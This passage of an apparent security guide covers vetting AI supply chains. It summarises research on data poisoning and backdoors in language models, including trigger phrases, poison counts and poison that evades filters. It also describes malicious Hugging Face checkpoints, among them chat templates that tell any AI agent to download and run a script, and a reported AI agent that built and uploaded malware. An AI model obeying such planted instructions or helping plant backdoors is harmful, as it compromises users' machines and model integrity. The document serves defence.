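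The odds are better for a small group with important permissions. Most of the 1,995 had never merged their own work without review, so the first query could not have flagged them. Of the 39 other people who had, it flagged three, or about 8%. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 in 100 people who seek release rights in a valuable project is an infiltrator, and that the same 8% rate applies to the honest ones. If the query caught every infiltrator, a flag would raise the probability from 1% to about 12%. It would be wrong to accuse someone on that basis, but an afternoon of checking would be worthwhile. A group of 20 such people would produce one or two false alarms on average.

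### Resolving a flag

Contributor A had recently taken over PCRE2, a library for finding patterns in text, after meeting its former maintainer in person. The contributor had also made commits using an email address from a large American technology company, and Nealon confirmed on the company's website that A worked there.

A vetter could first ask whether the change of maintainer explains the flags. It probably explains both, since a new principal maintainer does much of the work and may have nobody to review it. The vetter should then confirm the handover with the former maintainer, using contact details that didn't come from A, and ask what each of them checked when they met.

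The vetter should also confirm A's employer by writing to A's company email address, because anyone can put any address in a Git commit. A reply would help connect the account to the employee, which the company's website can't do because it shows only that someone of that name works there.

Together, these checks would make the innocent explanation much more likely, although the Drift case shows that meetings and employment histories aren't conclusive. Collin would also have confirmed that he chose to give Tan a larger role, but he couldn't have described meeting Tan, who had no established employer to vouch for him.

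A has merged 43 changes that nobody else reviewed, so the project would be safer with a second reviewer even if the vetter is satisfied about A's identity. If the vetter can't confirm the explanation, asking for a second reviewer would also be reasonable, because it limits the possible damage without declaring A guilty. Nealon similarly advises investigating without presuming malice, and warns that too much caution could discourage legitimate contributors.

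### Signs that justify a closer look

Several signs together are more useful than any one alone. IC3 likewise tells employers to consider fraud when several signs apply to the same applicant. Some of its signs involve payment, such as a bank account under another name or a request for cryptocurrency, so they could help vet a paid annotator but not a volunteer.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What an attacker who knew about it could change |
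|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed self-merges soon after arriving | A handover, or a project with one active maintainer | Wait longer, or use another persona as reviewer |
| A large share of the work in a short time | An enthusiastic newcomer | Work more slowly |
| Support from accounts with no other activity | Frustrated users | Give those accounts a history first |
| Refusal of every call or meeting | Privacy, disability or shyness | Send a stand-in |
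| The same documents, portfolio or email address under several names | A change of name, or a shared business | Obtain separate ones for each persona |
| Replies that seem to come from different people | Translation software, or a shared account | Use one person or AI system for all replies |
| Evasive answers about a faulty release | Embarrassment | Prepare a plausible explanation |

Attackers adapt, but adapting takes work. North Korean workers "notice what you guys have noticed" and improve their security, according to a remark in Fortune. The security firm Group-IB found the same GitHub repositories, email accounts and portfolio sites behind several false developer identities, probably because reusing them saved work. An attacker who stopped reusing them would have to build a separate set for each persona.

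Requiring a second reviewer for every change is better than only watching for self-merges. An attacker might also control the reviewer's account, so important changes should be reviewed by someone whose identity the project has already checked.

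## Vetting the suppliers of training data

A project can ask a would-be maintainer for a passport and a video call, but it can't do this for everyone whose text, labels or clicks enter the training data. For each batch, the vetter therefore has to find the person or organisation closest to the data's source that can take responsibility for it.

### Who can answer for each kind of data

| Supplier | Who can answer for the data | What to ask for |
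|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web authors | Nobody, or at best the site that published the text | Nothing from the author. From whoever collected the pages: addresses, dates, and which passages came from visitors |
| Curators of public datasets | The curator, if the account belongs to a known person or organisation | A list of sources, the filtering code, and a fixed copy of the files |
| Annotation firms and subcontractors | The firm that signed the contract | Names of subcontractors, a permanent number for each worker, the instructions workers received, and a right to audit |
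| Preference raters | Their employer, or the project if it hired them | Every rating linked to a rater's number, with the time it took |
| Users who give feedback | An account holder, often known only by an email address | Nothing from the user. From whoever runs the service: account age, and how much feedback each account gave |

When the text comes from anonymous web authors, the curator is the most useful person to vet. A curator can usually explain each filtering rule, and a vetter can run the filtering code on a few hundred pages to see whether it gives the same result.

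The fixed copy matters because some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages again. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research showing that an attacker could buy addresses on such a list and change what people download. The project may therefore train on different text from what an honest curator checked.

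An annotation firm signs a contract, so the project can withhold payment or sue. But the firm may pass the work to a subcontractor, which may hire freelancers. The manager who writes the annotators' instructions also needs vetting, because one biased instruction can affect thousands of labels from honest workers.

A small number of bad labels can do a lot of harm, and one annotator could easily produce 100. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models to sort security alerts into malicious and harmless. The training data combined 1,000 correctly labelled alerts with about 100 malicious alerts from a single user, all labelled harmless. Both models then labelled every malicious alert from that user in the test as harmless, while still sorting 82.7% of ordinary alerts correctly. The alerts were artificial and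 much simpler than real ones.

Preference raters have less freedom, because a rater who can't write prompts can't add a trigger to them. A project should therefore avoid having the same person write prompts and rate responses, and should check whether one subcontractor does both.

Users are harder to hold to account than any other group except web authors. The developer can ignore feedback from new accounts and limit how much any one account contributes, but an attacker with many accounts can get around both rules. The simplest protection is to use feedback to find problems, then have known raters judge the examples before anyone trains on them.

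### How few documents can be enough

How much checking a project needs depends on how much bad material an attacker has to supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that for simple backdoors, the number of bad documents mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the amount as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a great deal of text.

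They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

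The main backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters.

Souly and colleagues tested two other triggered behaviours: switching from English to German and, in a fine-tuned model, complying with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

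One annotator could write 90 examples in a few days. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that adversaries could infiltrate them. They say researchers have paid less attention to how practical this would be.

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though sometimes slowly. Further pre-training on ordinary text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the harmful-request backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but only after about 100,000 examples. Training directly against the bad behaviour worked much faster. Training the models to answer German questions in English almost removed the language-switching backdoor from one model, and about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have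 suitable examples to train on, so this test probably overstates how well the defence would work in practice.

The experiments leave some large gaps. Souly and colleagues trained no models with more than 13 billion parameters, did not put their models through realistic post-training, and tested only fairly simple behaviours that are easy to measure.

### What later studies add

A limited search found no direct replication or rebuttal of these experiments, but several studies from 2026 are relevant to the gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent issues an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data for post-training. With a trigger that could occur in normal use, the largest model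 issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

In a single training run with a rarer trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a similar run with 200 times as much poisoned data. A backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training, but the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every behaviour. Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite the Souly experiments as another case of a backdoor surviving post-training. Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive the simplified post-training they tried.

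Graf and colleagues had a milder aim, to make models prefer one company to its rival. About 40% of the effect remained after clean fine-tuning in their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters. Less than 15% remained in their two largest, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable. The two groups planted different kinds of behaviour, used different post-training and tested no model above 4 billion parameters, so it would be unwise to assume that either trend holds for the largest models.

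Other results are similarly mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier research in which poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data had lasting effects for three of four attack aims. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests was enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, close to the numbers Souly and colleagues found. Clean preference training then switched that backdoor off. Later training may remove some poison, but a project can't rely on it instead of checking suppliers.

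The poisoned share of the training data still matters for a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as that share grew. It didn't study backdoors, so its results neither support nor contradict the finding about 250 documents.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in a training set. Of the 181,857 pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. About 72% of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and filters kept 5.5% of those. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed, so a stranger would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who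 avoided such pages would need far fewer.

These were simulations with one set of filters, and spam controls on real sites might block many of the comments. Still, Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach the necessary scale. They suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing each page with an earlier copy to spot text that visitors have added. These measures rely on where a passage came from, so they don't require knowing who wrote it.

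### Sampling by contributor

If 250 bad documents do get into a dataset, a spot check may miss them. The chance of meeting at least one is approximately:

*1 − (1 − share of documents that are bad)^(number checked)*

Suppose a dataset contains 10 million documents, of which 250 (0.0025%) are poisoned, and a reviewer checks 10,000 at random. The sample has about a 22% chance of including even one poisoned document. At two minutes per document, the review would take about 333 hours and would probably miss them all.

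Now suppose that one contributor supplied 1,000 documents, including all 250 bad ones. Because a quarter of that contributor's documents are bad, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes checking ten of them has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewer doesn't know whom to check. If 10,000 contributors each supplied 1,000 documents, checking ten from everyone would mean reading 100,000 documents. A random sample of 100,000 from the whole collection would have about a 92% chance of including a bad document, so sampling equally from each contributor barely helps by itself.

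The advantage comes from choosing which contributors to check. If 9,000 of them have already passed careful vetting, the reviewer can take ten documents from each of the other 1,000. This takes as long as the original random check, but raises the chance of sampling a bad document from 22% to 94% if the attacker is among those 1,000. A patient infiltrator may have passed the vetting, so the reviewer should also check some documents from established contributors. Sampling should continue with every delivery, since an infiltrator's first 20 batches may be clean.

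Sampling by contributor also makes a discovery more useful. A bad document found in a random check might not lead to any others, but one linked to a contributor gives the reviewer that contributor's other 999 documents to read. An attacker could respond by spreading the 250 bad documents over 25 personas, ten each. If the reviewer checked ten documents from every persona, the chance of finding at least one bad document would still be about 92%, but this would probably expose only one or two of the personas. The project would then have to look for links between accounts.

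A project should therefore sample by contributor whenever it knows who supplied each document. But these figures hold only if a reviewer who reads a bad document recognises it.

### Poisoned data that looks clean

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with fine-tuning data that made models favour a chosen country, public figure or religion. The examples looked like ordinary short answers to ordinary questions, and no defence applied only to the data reliably stopped the attack.

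They tried 11 such defences. One, included for comparison, removed a tenth of the examples at random. Others looked for unusual words, asked another AI model to judge the examples, or had a model rewrite every answer. Some versions had information that no real defender would have, including a full description of the attack and its target. One classifier, trained on actual poisoned examples, stopped the attack for only one of the four targets in the model they tested it on.

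The word filters and AI judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples and flagged clean data at similar rates, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. After an AI judge with full knowledge of the attack had filtered the data favouring the United Kingdom, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still named the UK as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% after random removal.

If a reviewer could recognise only 6% of bad documents, the chance of catching one would fall from 94% to about 14% in the contributor example, and from 22% to about 1.5% in the random check of 10,000. Even these figures would overstate how useful the review is if the reviewer also wrongly flagged clean documents at the same rate.

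The experiment has limits that matter for vetting. Draganov and colleagues mostly used datasets in which every example was poisoned, and the attack weakened as they mixed in clean data. They found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that it depended on the number. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test human reviewers. Filters are still worthwhile, because similar AI judges caught every poisoned example in several attacks from earlier research.

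If reading the data can't show whether it is safe, a project has to know who made it and how. A supplier may secretly depart from the agreed process and still deliver a dataset that looks as harmless as one made properly. The project can ask suppliers about their process, repeat parts of it and limit how much it depends on any one supplier. Draganov and colleagues likewise recommend combining information about the data's origin with checks on whole datasets and on the trained model.

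### Records and caps

A project should start with signed provenance records, because it can't sample or limit contributors without knowing who supplied what. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Each contributor's record should give the date, the sources, the tools or models used and the instructions followed. It should also include a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. The contributor then signs the record.

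Recording the source of each item might add an hour or two per batch for a curator who already uses scripts. It is more work for an annotation firm, which has to attach a worker's number to every item. For most web text, the best available record is a page address and a date.

The main weakness is that a contributor can sign a false account. Jia Tan signed XZ's release packages too. The project can reduce this risk by repeating the work where possible. If a supplier says that a particular model wrote the data from particular instructions, the project can run that model on those instructions and train on the new output instead of the supplier's data. Any changes the supplier made outside the stated process would then not reach the trained model. This takes computing time, doesn't work for human writing, and requires the project to trust whoever supplied the model instead.

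Capping how much of the dataset can come from one source should help against attacks like the one Draganov and colleagues tested, which need a large percentage of the data. Caps are much weaker against attacks that need a fixed number of documents. In a dataset of 10 million documents, a 1% cap still allows 100,000 from one source, 400 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

A cap of 100 documents per contributor would be below the number that worked in the poisoning attack, but the project would need 100,000 contributors to fill the dataset, and an attacker could get around the cap with three personas. Strict caps also exclude good data from the best sources. They make more sense for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and the project can check that contributors are different people. A cap should apply to the annotation firm as well as to each worker, since a dishonest manager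 could influence every worker's output.

### Checking annotators and raters

The contract with an annotation firm should require the firm to name every subcontractor and get approval before adding another. The firm can keep workers' legal names private if it gives each person one permanent number and lets an auditor check a sample of these numbers against identity documents. The firm may charge more for this or refuse, especially if the customer is small. Disclosure also helps only if the firm knows who does the work. North Korean workers have passed their jobs to freelancers, and an annotator could do the same without the firm noticing.

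Hidden test items, which are comparisons with known answers mixed into the ordinary work, can catch many careless raters. They are less useful against infiltrators. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 pairs, 50 of which are hidden tests, and cheats only on one topic that makes up 2% of the pairs. An honest rater who makes mistakes 5% of the time would get 2.5 tests wrong on average. An infiltrator with the same error rate on other topics would get about 3.5 wrong, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart.

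Tests on the right topic would expose the infiltrator quickly, but the project would have to guess the topic. It could at least write extra tests on subjects that would attract an attacker, such as computer security or a disputed election. Tests at this rate add about 5% to the rating bill, not counting the time to write them. The project also has to replace them regularly, because raters may recognise repeated items or share the answers.

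With overlapping assignments, several people rate the same item without seeing one another's answers. If an attacker controls 5% of raters and each item goes to one rater, the attacker decides 5% of the results. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each item, the attacker needs two of the three and decides about 0.7%. Out of 100,000 comparisons, the attacker then decides about 725 instead of 5,000, but the project pays for three times as many ratings.

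Overlap should also help with factual labels like those in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment, where a second annotator would probably have objected to calling malicious alerts harmless. Preferences are harder to check, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better. A project should look for raters who disagree with others mainly on one subject, then ask them to explain a few of their choices.

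The calculation assumes that raters act independently. Three raters at one firm may all follow the same biased instruction, and an attacker who can influence assignments may place two of their own raters on the same item. The project should therefore assign items itself and, for important data, use raters from at least two firms. A cheaper option is to triple-check only new workers and sensitive subjects.

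### Training with and without a source

A project can also train two otherwise identical models, one with a supplier's data and one without, and compare their behaviour. Only this check measures what the data does to a model, so it can reveal a problem that nobody can see in the text.

Retraining a model without each source in turn is expensive at full size, so most projects would use small models. Graf and colleagues report that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four servers. At an assumed $25 per server-hour, one run would cost about $900. Testing 20 sources separately would take 21 runs, including one with all the sources for comparison, and cost about $19,000. The project could save money by removing several sources at a time and splitting a group only if removing it changed the results.

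Tests on small models may be misleading, though. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a test on the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have greatly understated the danger to the 4-billion-parameter one. Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so a project can't simply correct for model size. Random variation between training runs can also look like an effect of the data, and repeating each run three times to check for this would triple the cost.

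The comparison works only if the tests happen to cover the affected behaviour. Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned Qwen model scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts and the clean version 86%, a gap that a busy team might attribute to chance. On malicious alerts from the targeted user, the poisoned version wrongly cleared 100% and the clean one 71%. The difference was much larger with Llama, 100% against 20%, but in both cases the team would have had to test that user's alerts separately to see it.

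A trigger makes the search even harder. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests, while the clean model scored 58.3%. A project that compared only those scores would have had no reason to reject the supplier.

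## Vetting the providers of checkpoints

Most people who adapt an open-weight model start from a checkpoint that somebody else has published. They can't sample its training data or retrain it without the data from a supplier they distrust. They can still find out who published the checkpoint, which earlier model it came from and what other files come with it, and detect changes to any of these.

### Original developers and publishers of copies

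Customers can contact an original developer such as Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, and courts can hold it responsible. Someone who publishes an altered copy of Qwen may be known only by an account name. How much users must trust that person depends largely on whether they can repeat the alteration themselves on the model that was copied.

| Copy | What its publisher did | Can a user repeat it? |
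|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Stored the weights less precisely to save space | Usually, with the parent and a free tool |
| Merged | Combined the weights of two or more models by a formula | Yes, if the publisher names the parents and the settings |
| "Uncensored" | Edited or retrained the model so that it stops refusing requests | Sometimes, if the publisher explains the method |
| Fine-tuned | Trained the model further on other data | Rarely, because the data is often private and a second run gives slightly different weights |

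Compressed copies are popular because they fit on ordinary computers. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* reports that models in GGUF, a file format designed for this purpose, are 50–75% smaller. A model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, would shrink to between 4 and 8 gigabytes.

People also modify and republish models that others have already modified. In November 2026 a file called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF appeared on Hugging Face. Its name suggests that Alibaba trained the model, that a publisher called Huihui removed its refusals ("abliteration" is one way of doing this), and that someone else compressed the result. The account that uploaded it had also added a Windows trojan.

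Merging models quickly lengthens the list of parties to vet. If one person merges two fine-tuned models from different developers, another removes the refusals and a third compresses the result, seven parties have had a chance to tamper with it. Assuming each independently had a 0.5% chance of tampering, the chance that at least one did would be about 3.4%. The last publisher matters most, because whoever uploads the final file can replace everything the others did.

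An uncensored copy is a particularly convenient disguise for a tampered model, because the original developer is unlikely to offer an official version that people could use instead.

### Downloads, likes and account age

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). An account called Open-OSS then published a fake version on Hugging Face. The security firm HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the fake rose to first place among the site's trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

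HiddenLayer thinks the fake model's like and download counts were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The evidence is weaker for the downloads because HiddenLayer offers no similar breakdown of them, so the number of real people who installed the fake remains unknown.

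The fake's description copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to run a start-up file, which on Windows installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. A user who had followed a link from OpenAI's website would have reached the real model.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded on 24 April under another account, that contained a nearly identical malicious script. Several had names describing them as compressed, merged or uncensored copies. One name suggested a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude, which would have given it the benefit of both companies' reputations, probably without their knowledge.

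An account's age is also weak evidence. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered at the end of November 2026. On Hugging Face, 175 accounts, most of which had existed since the previous year, hosted 3,501 promotional pages. The pages mainly advertised game cheats, but the attackers had also created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. On GitHub, the campaign's accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository.

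Likes, stars and old accounts are weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can get them easily and a malicious model is about as likely to have them as a legitimate one. Genuine downloads aren't much better evidence, since they mostly show that people wanted the model, and few of those people will have inspected the file. A small download count is no reason for suspicion, because every honest publisher starts with one.

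### A template that changed after the upload

Düzgün found five malicious repositories among Hugging Face's 3.27 million, and they had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November 2026. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", which is probably too many, because a download didn't infect anyone by itself and some downloads may have come from automated tools.

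Two accounts published the five models. One of them, Mir2k, published the two that had a trojan at the end of the file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that these two accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Programs that run such files never read as far as the trojan. In one of the files, Mir2k also compressed the trojan, which hid the patterns that scanners use to recognise a program. Antivirus software flagged neither file.

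On 26 November Mir2k replaced the models' ordinary chat templates with ones that prompted users to run a command that unpacked the trojan. ThreatRoundup dates the first uploads to 22 November. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November. Mir2k therefore waited between 4 and 12 days after the first uploads, compared with more than two years in the attack on XZ Utils.

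Even this short wait was enough to defeat the common habit of checking a template only once. A careful user who read it on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but would have received the harmful version the next day if their software fetched updates automatically. A check for extra data at the end of the file would have exposed the trojan from the start, but few users would have known to run one.

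Mir2k's account had some warning signs. It was new, and it had created 14 repositories on a single day, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. None of this proves an attack, but someone choosing between several copies of the same model would have very little reason to choose this account's copy.

The other account, timdedid, published one file under three names. When a user's question contained a common phrase, the file's template inserted an instruction for any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script. This template seems to have been harmful from the first upload, so reading it once would have been enough to catch it.

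### An AI agent as publisher

On 24 November 2026 a new account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent belonged to a hacking system called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

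Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's passwords and task list, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent. Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with a second fake model. This one contained no weights, and Hugging Face's scanner gave no warning.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were disguised as models. Nine were tests, and the other two were meant to receive stolen data. Those last two were empty, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

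The attack failed. It was also not long-term infiltration, since the agent made no effort to earn trust. But it suggests that an attacker could use an agent to replace banned repositories about as fast as a hub removes them. A list of bad accounts would then be of little use, and users would do better to approve publishers individually.

### Confirming the publisher and the parent

A vetter should reach an official model through a link on the developer's website rather than the hub's search box. This takes about a minute and would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter.

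Confirming who publishes a copy is harder. The vetter can look for a link from the original developer or another known organisation, and for people outside the hub who have used the publisher's earlier models. An account's display name can change, as the ARTEX account's did, so the vetter should record its permanent number if the hub provides one. Requiring a long, honest history excludes accounts like Mir2k, but doesn't protect against a publisher who has planned to misuse that history.

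The next step is to trace the copy to its parent. Hugging Face lets publishers name the parent on a model's page, but they can write anything there. The vetter can at least compare the number and size of the model's layers with those of the supposed parent. One of timdedid's files had a name that suggested Qwen 3.8 but held a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

If the copy is uncompressed, the vetter can also compare its weights directly with the parent's. Light fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a close match is fairly strong evidence of where the model came from. But an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a tiny fraction of the weights, so a match isn't evidence that the model is safe.

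Some publishers won't say which model they started from or how they changed it. It is sensible to choose a different model unless theirs does something no other model can.

### Formats, scripts and templates

Some model files can run code as soon as a user opens them. The best-known example is pickle, a general format for saving Python data, which PyTorch has long used for weights. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two pickle-based models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The security firm ReversingLabs found them after they had apparently been on Hugging Face for more than eight months. The files were deliberately broken, so Hugging Face's scanner missed them, but the harmful code came before the broken part and still ran.

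Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a short description of them. Choosing it takes almost no effort, since most large developers already publish in it. Anyone who has to open a pickle file is safer using PyTorch 2.6 or later, which by default loads only weights and blocks other code.

GGUF files are also fairly safe to open. JFrog knows of only one case in which merely loading one could run an attacker's code, and that relied on a flaw in the library llama-cpp-python that its developers have since fixed. Mir2k got around this protection by persuading the user to run the command.

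Even when the weights are in a safe format, other files in the download can run code. The first ARTEX model's configuration file pointed to Python scripts that would run before the weights loaded. The Transformers library runs such scripts only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, so the simplest policy is to leave it off and reject models that need it. If a model is worth an exception, someone should first read every script and look for code that contacts the internet, starts other programs or reads stored passwords.

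Anyone reading the code has to follow what it does and not rely on its labels. The fake Privacy Filter's script began with a dummy model and fake training output. The harmful part was in a function whose name suggested that it checked the file for damage.

Chat templates need the same attention, because anyone who redistributes a model can use one to plant hidden behaviour, as Fogel (2026) explains in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*. A template is readable text, usually short enough to check in half an hour. NHIMG's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk* recommends comparing it with the original developer's version. There is rarely a reason to add a condition, instruction or web address, so any such addition needs a good explanation.

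An organisation can also save its own reviewed template and set its software to always use that template, as ThreatRoundup suggests. Mir2k's update of 26 November would then not have affected the model's replies, although the trojan would still have been on the disk.

### Fixing the version and reviewing updates

Software that downloads a model from a hub by name usually gets the publisher's latest upload. To prevent this, the vetter records the exact version that passed the checks and configures the software to load only that one. Hugging Face gives every saved state of a repository its own identifier for this purpose. The vetter should also save a hash of each file, usually SHA-256.

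A GGUF file contains its own template, so changing the template changes the hash of the whole file. A user who had saved the hash of a Mir2k model would therefore have noticed the update even though the weights were the same. Comparing the two versions would then have revealed the new template.

Hashes also let people recognise a bad file under another name. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. On the same day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick could confirm this without downloading the model because Ollama listed the same hash that Düzgün had published.

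Fixing the version doesn't protect against a file that was already harmful when the vetter approved it, because the hash will still match. A fixed script can also fetch something new each time it runs. The fake Privacy Filter's script took its command from a public text-sharing page, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. Running an unfamiliar model on a machine with no internet access would have stopped this attack.

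Every update should go through the same checks as a new model. For an organisation that uses 20 models, each updated six times a year, that would mean 120 reviews, or 60 hours of work at half an hour each. Most of those updates probably won't matter to the organisation. If it accepted only one update per model per year, the total would fall to ten hours.

Waiting before accepting updates is useful here, as it is for software packages. A week's delay would have been enough to avoid Mir2k's altered templates, but not the two pickle files that stayed online for eight months, so a delay can't replace the review.

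### Compressing the model oneself

The publisher of compressed copies had the highest score in the earlier ranking of roles, but users can often avoid relying on one by downloading the original developer's weights in safetensors format and compressing them with a free tool. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this usually takes well under an hour on an ordinary computer, though it needs enough disk space for both versions. The new file contains nothing after the end of its data, and its template comes from the original developer.

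Someone who already has a suspect GGUF file can use Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, to check its template and look for extra data. The tool can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Rebuilding removes a hidden program but keeps any change the publisher made to the weights, so starting again from the official parent is safer.

Neither method helps if the parent is bad. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously once someone compresses it to GGUF. The attacker uses the small rounding errors that compression introduces. An honest user would complete the attack by compressing the model, so it is important to test the compressed file as well as its parent.

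Merged models are nearly as easy to rebuild when the publisher gives the recipe. A user who rebuilds one still has to vet each parent model, but no longer has to trust the person who combined them. Fine-tuned models are the difficult case because the user can't separate the useful training from anything else the publisher did.

### Signatures and records of origin

A saved hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the vetter first checked it, and a digital signature can also show who published it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. The user's software recalculates the hashes, verifies the signature, and checks that the signer is the one the user expected.

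Signing the whole folder is useful because the November attacks worked through templates and configuration files, which a signature on the weights alone might not cover. Publishers can sign with a long-term key or a free service called Sigstore. Sigstore confirms that the signer controls a particular email account or automated workflow, issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. A company can search that log for signatures made in its name by someone else.

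Users can easily neglect to check who the signer is. Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on its fake Privacy Filter under its own name. Users have to check that the signer is OpenAI, and they have to learn OpenAI's signing identity from somewhere other than the download page.

A file with the right signature can still be unsafe, as Jia Tan's signed XZ packages showed. A developer can sign a model without knowing that an annotator has poisoned it, and someone who steals the developer's signing account can sign malicious files in the developer's name.

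SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, deals with how somebody made a file. Its build levels ask for progressively stronger evidence:

1. The publisher supplies a record of how it built the file.
2. A hosted build service creates and signs that record.
3. The service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the people who run it.

For a compressed model, a record at the third level could establish that a named tool produced this exact file from a parent with a given hash. With such a record, Mir2k could not have added a trojan afterwards without breaking the match between the file and the record. NHIMG recommends a verifiable chain from the source repository to the file in use. The record would not show whether the parent was trustworthy. Such records are harder to produce for training, which may run for weeks on hardware that no standard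 build service controls.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, such as its parent models, datasets and software, ideally with a hash for each. Two established formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have sections for AI models. The list is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a parent model turns out to contain a backdoor, a company with good records can take minutes to find every product that depends on it. But the supplier writes the list, so an infiltrator can leave something out.

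It is unclear how many publishers had adopted these standards by late 2026. NVIDIA began signing models in its own catalogue in 2025. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual changes and marks signed changes as verified. But in 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA advised recording any unsigned model as an open risk, which suggests that companies still come across many of them. A project could reasonably require signatures from large developers now, but requiring them from everyone would probably mean giving up most community copies.

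### The hub as a point of trust

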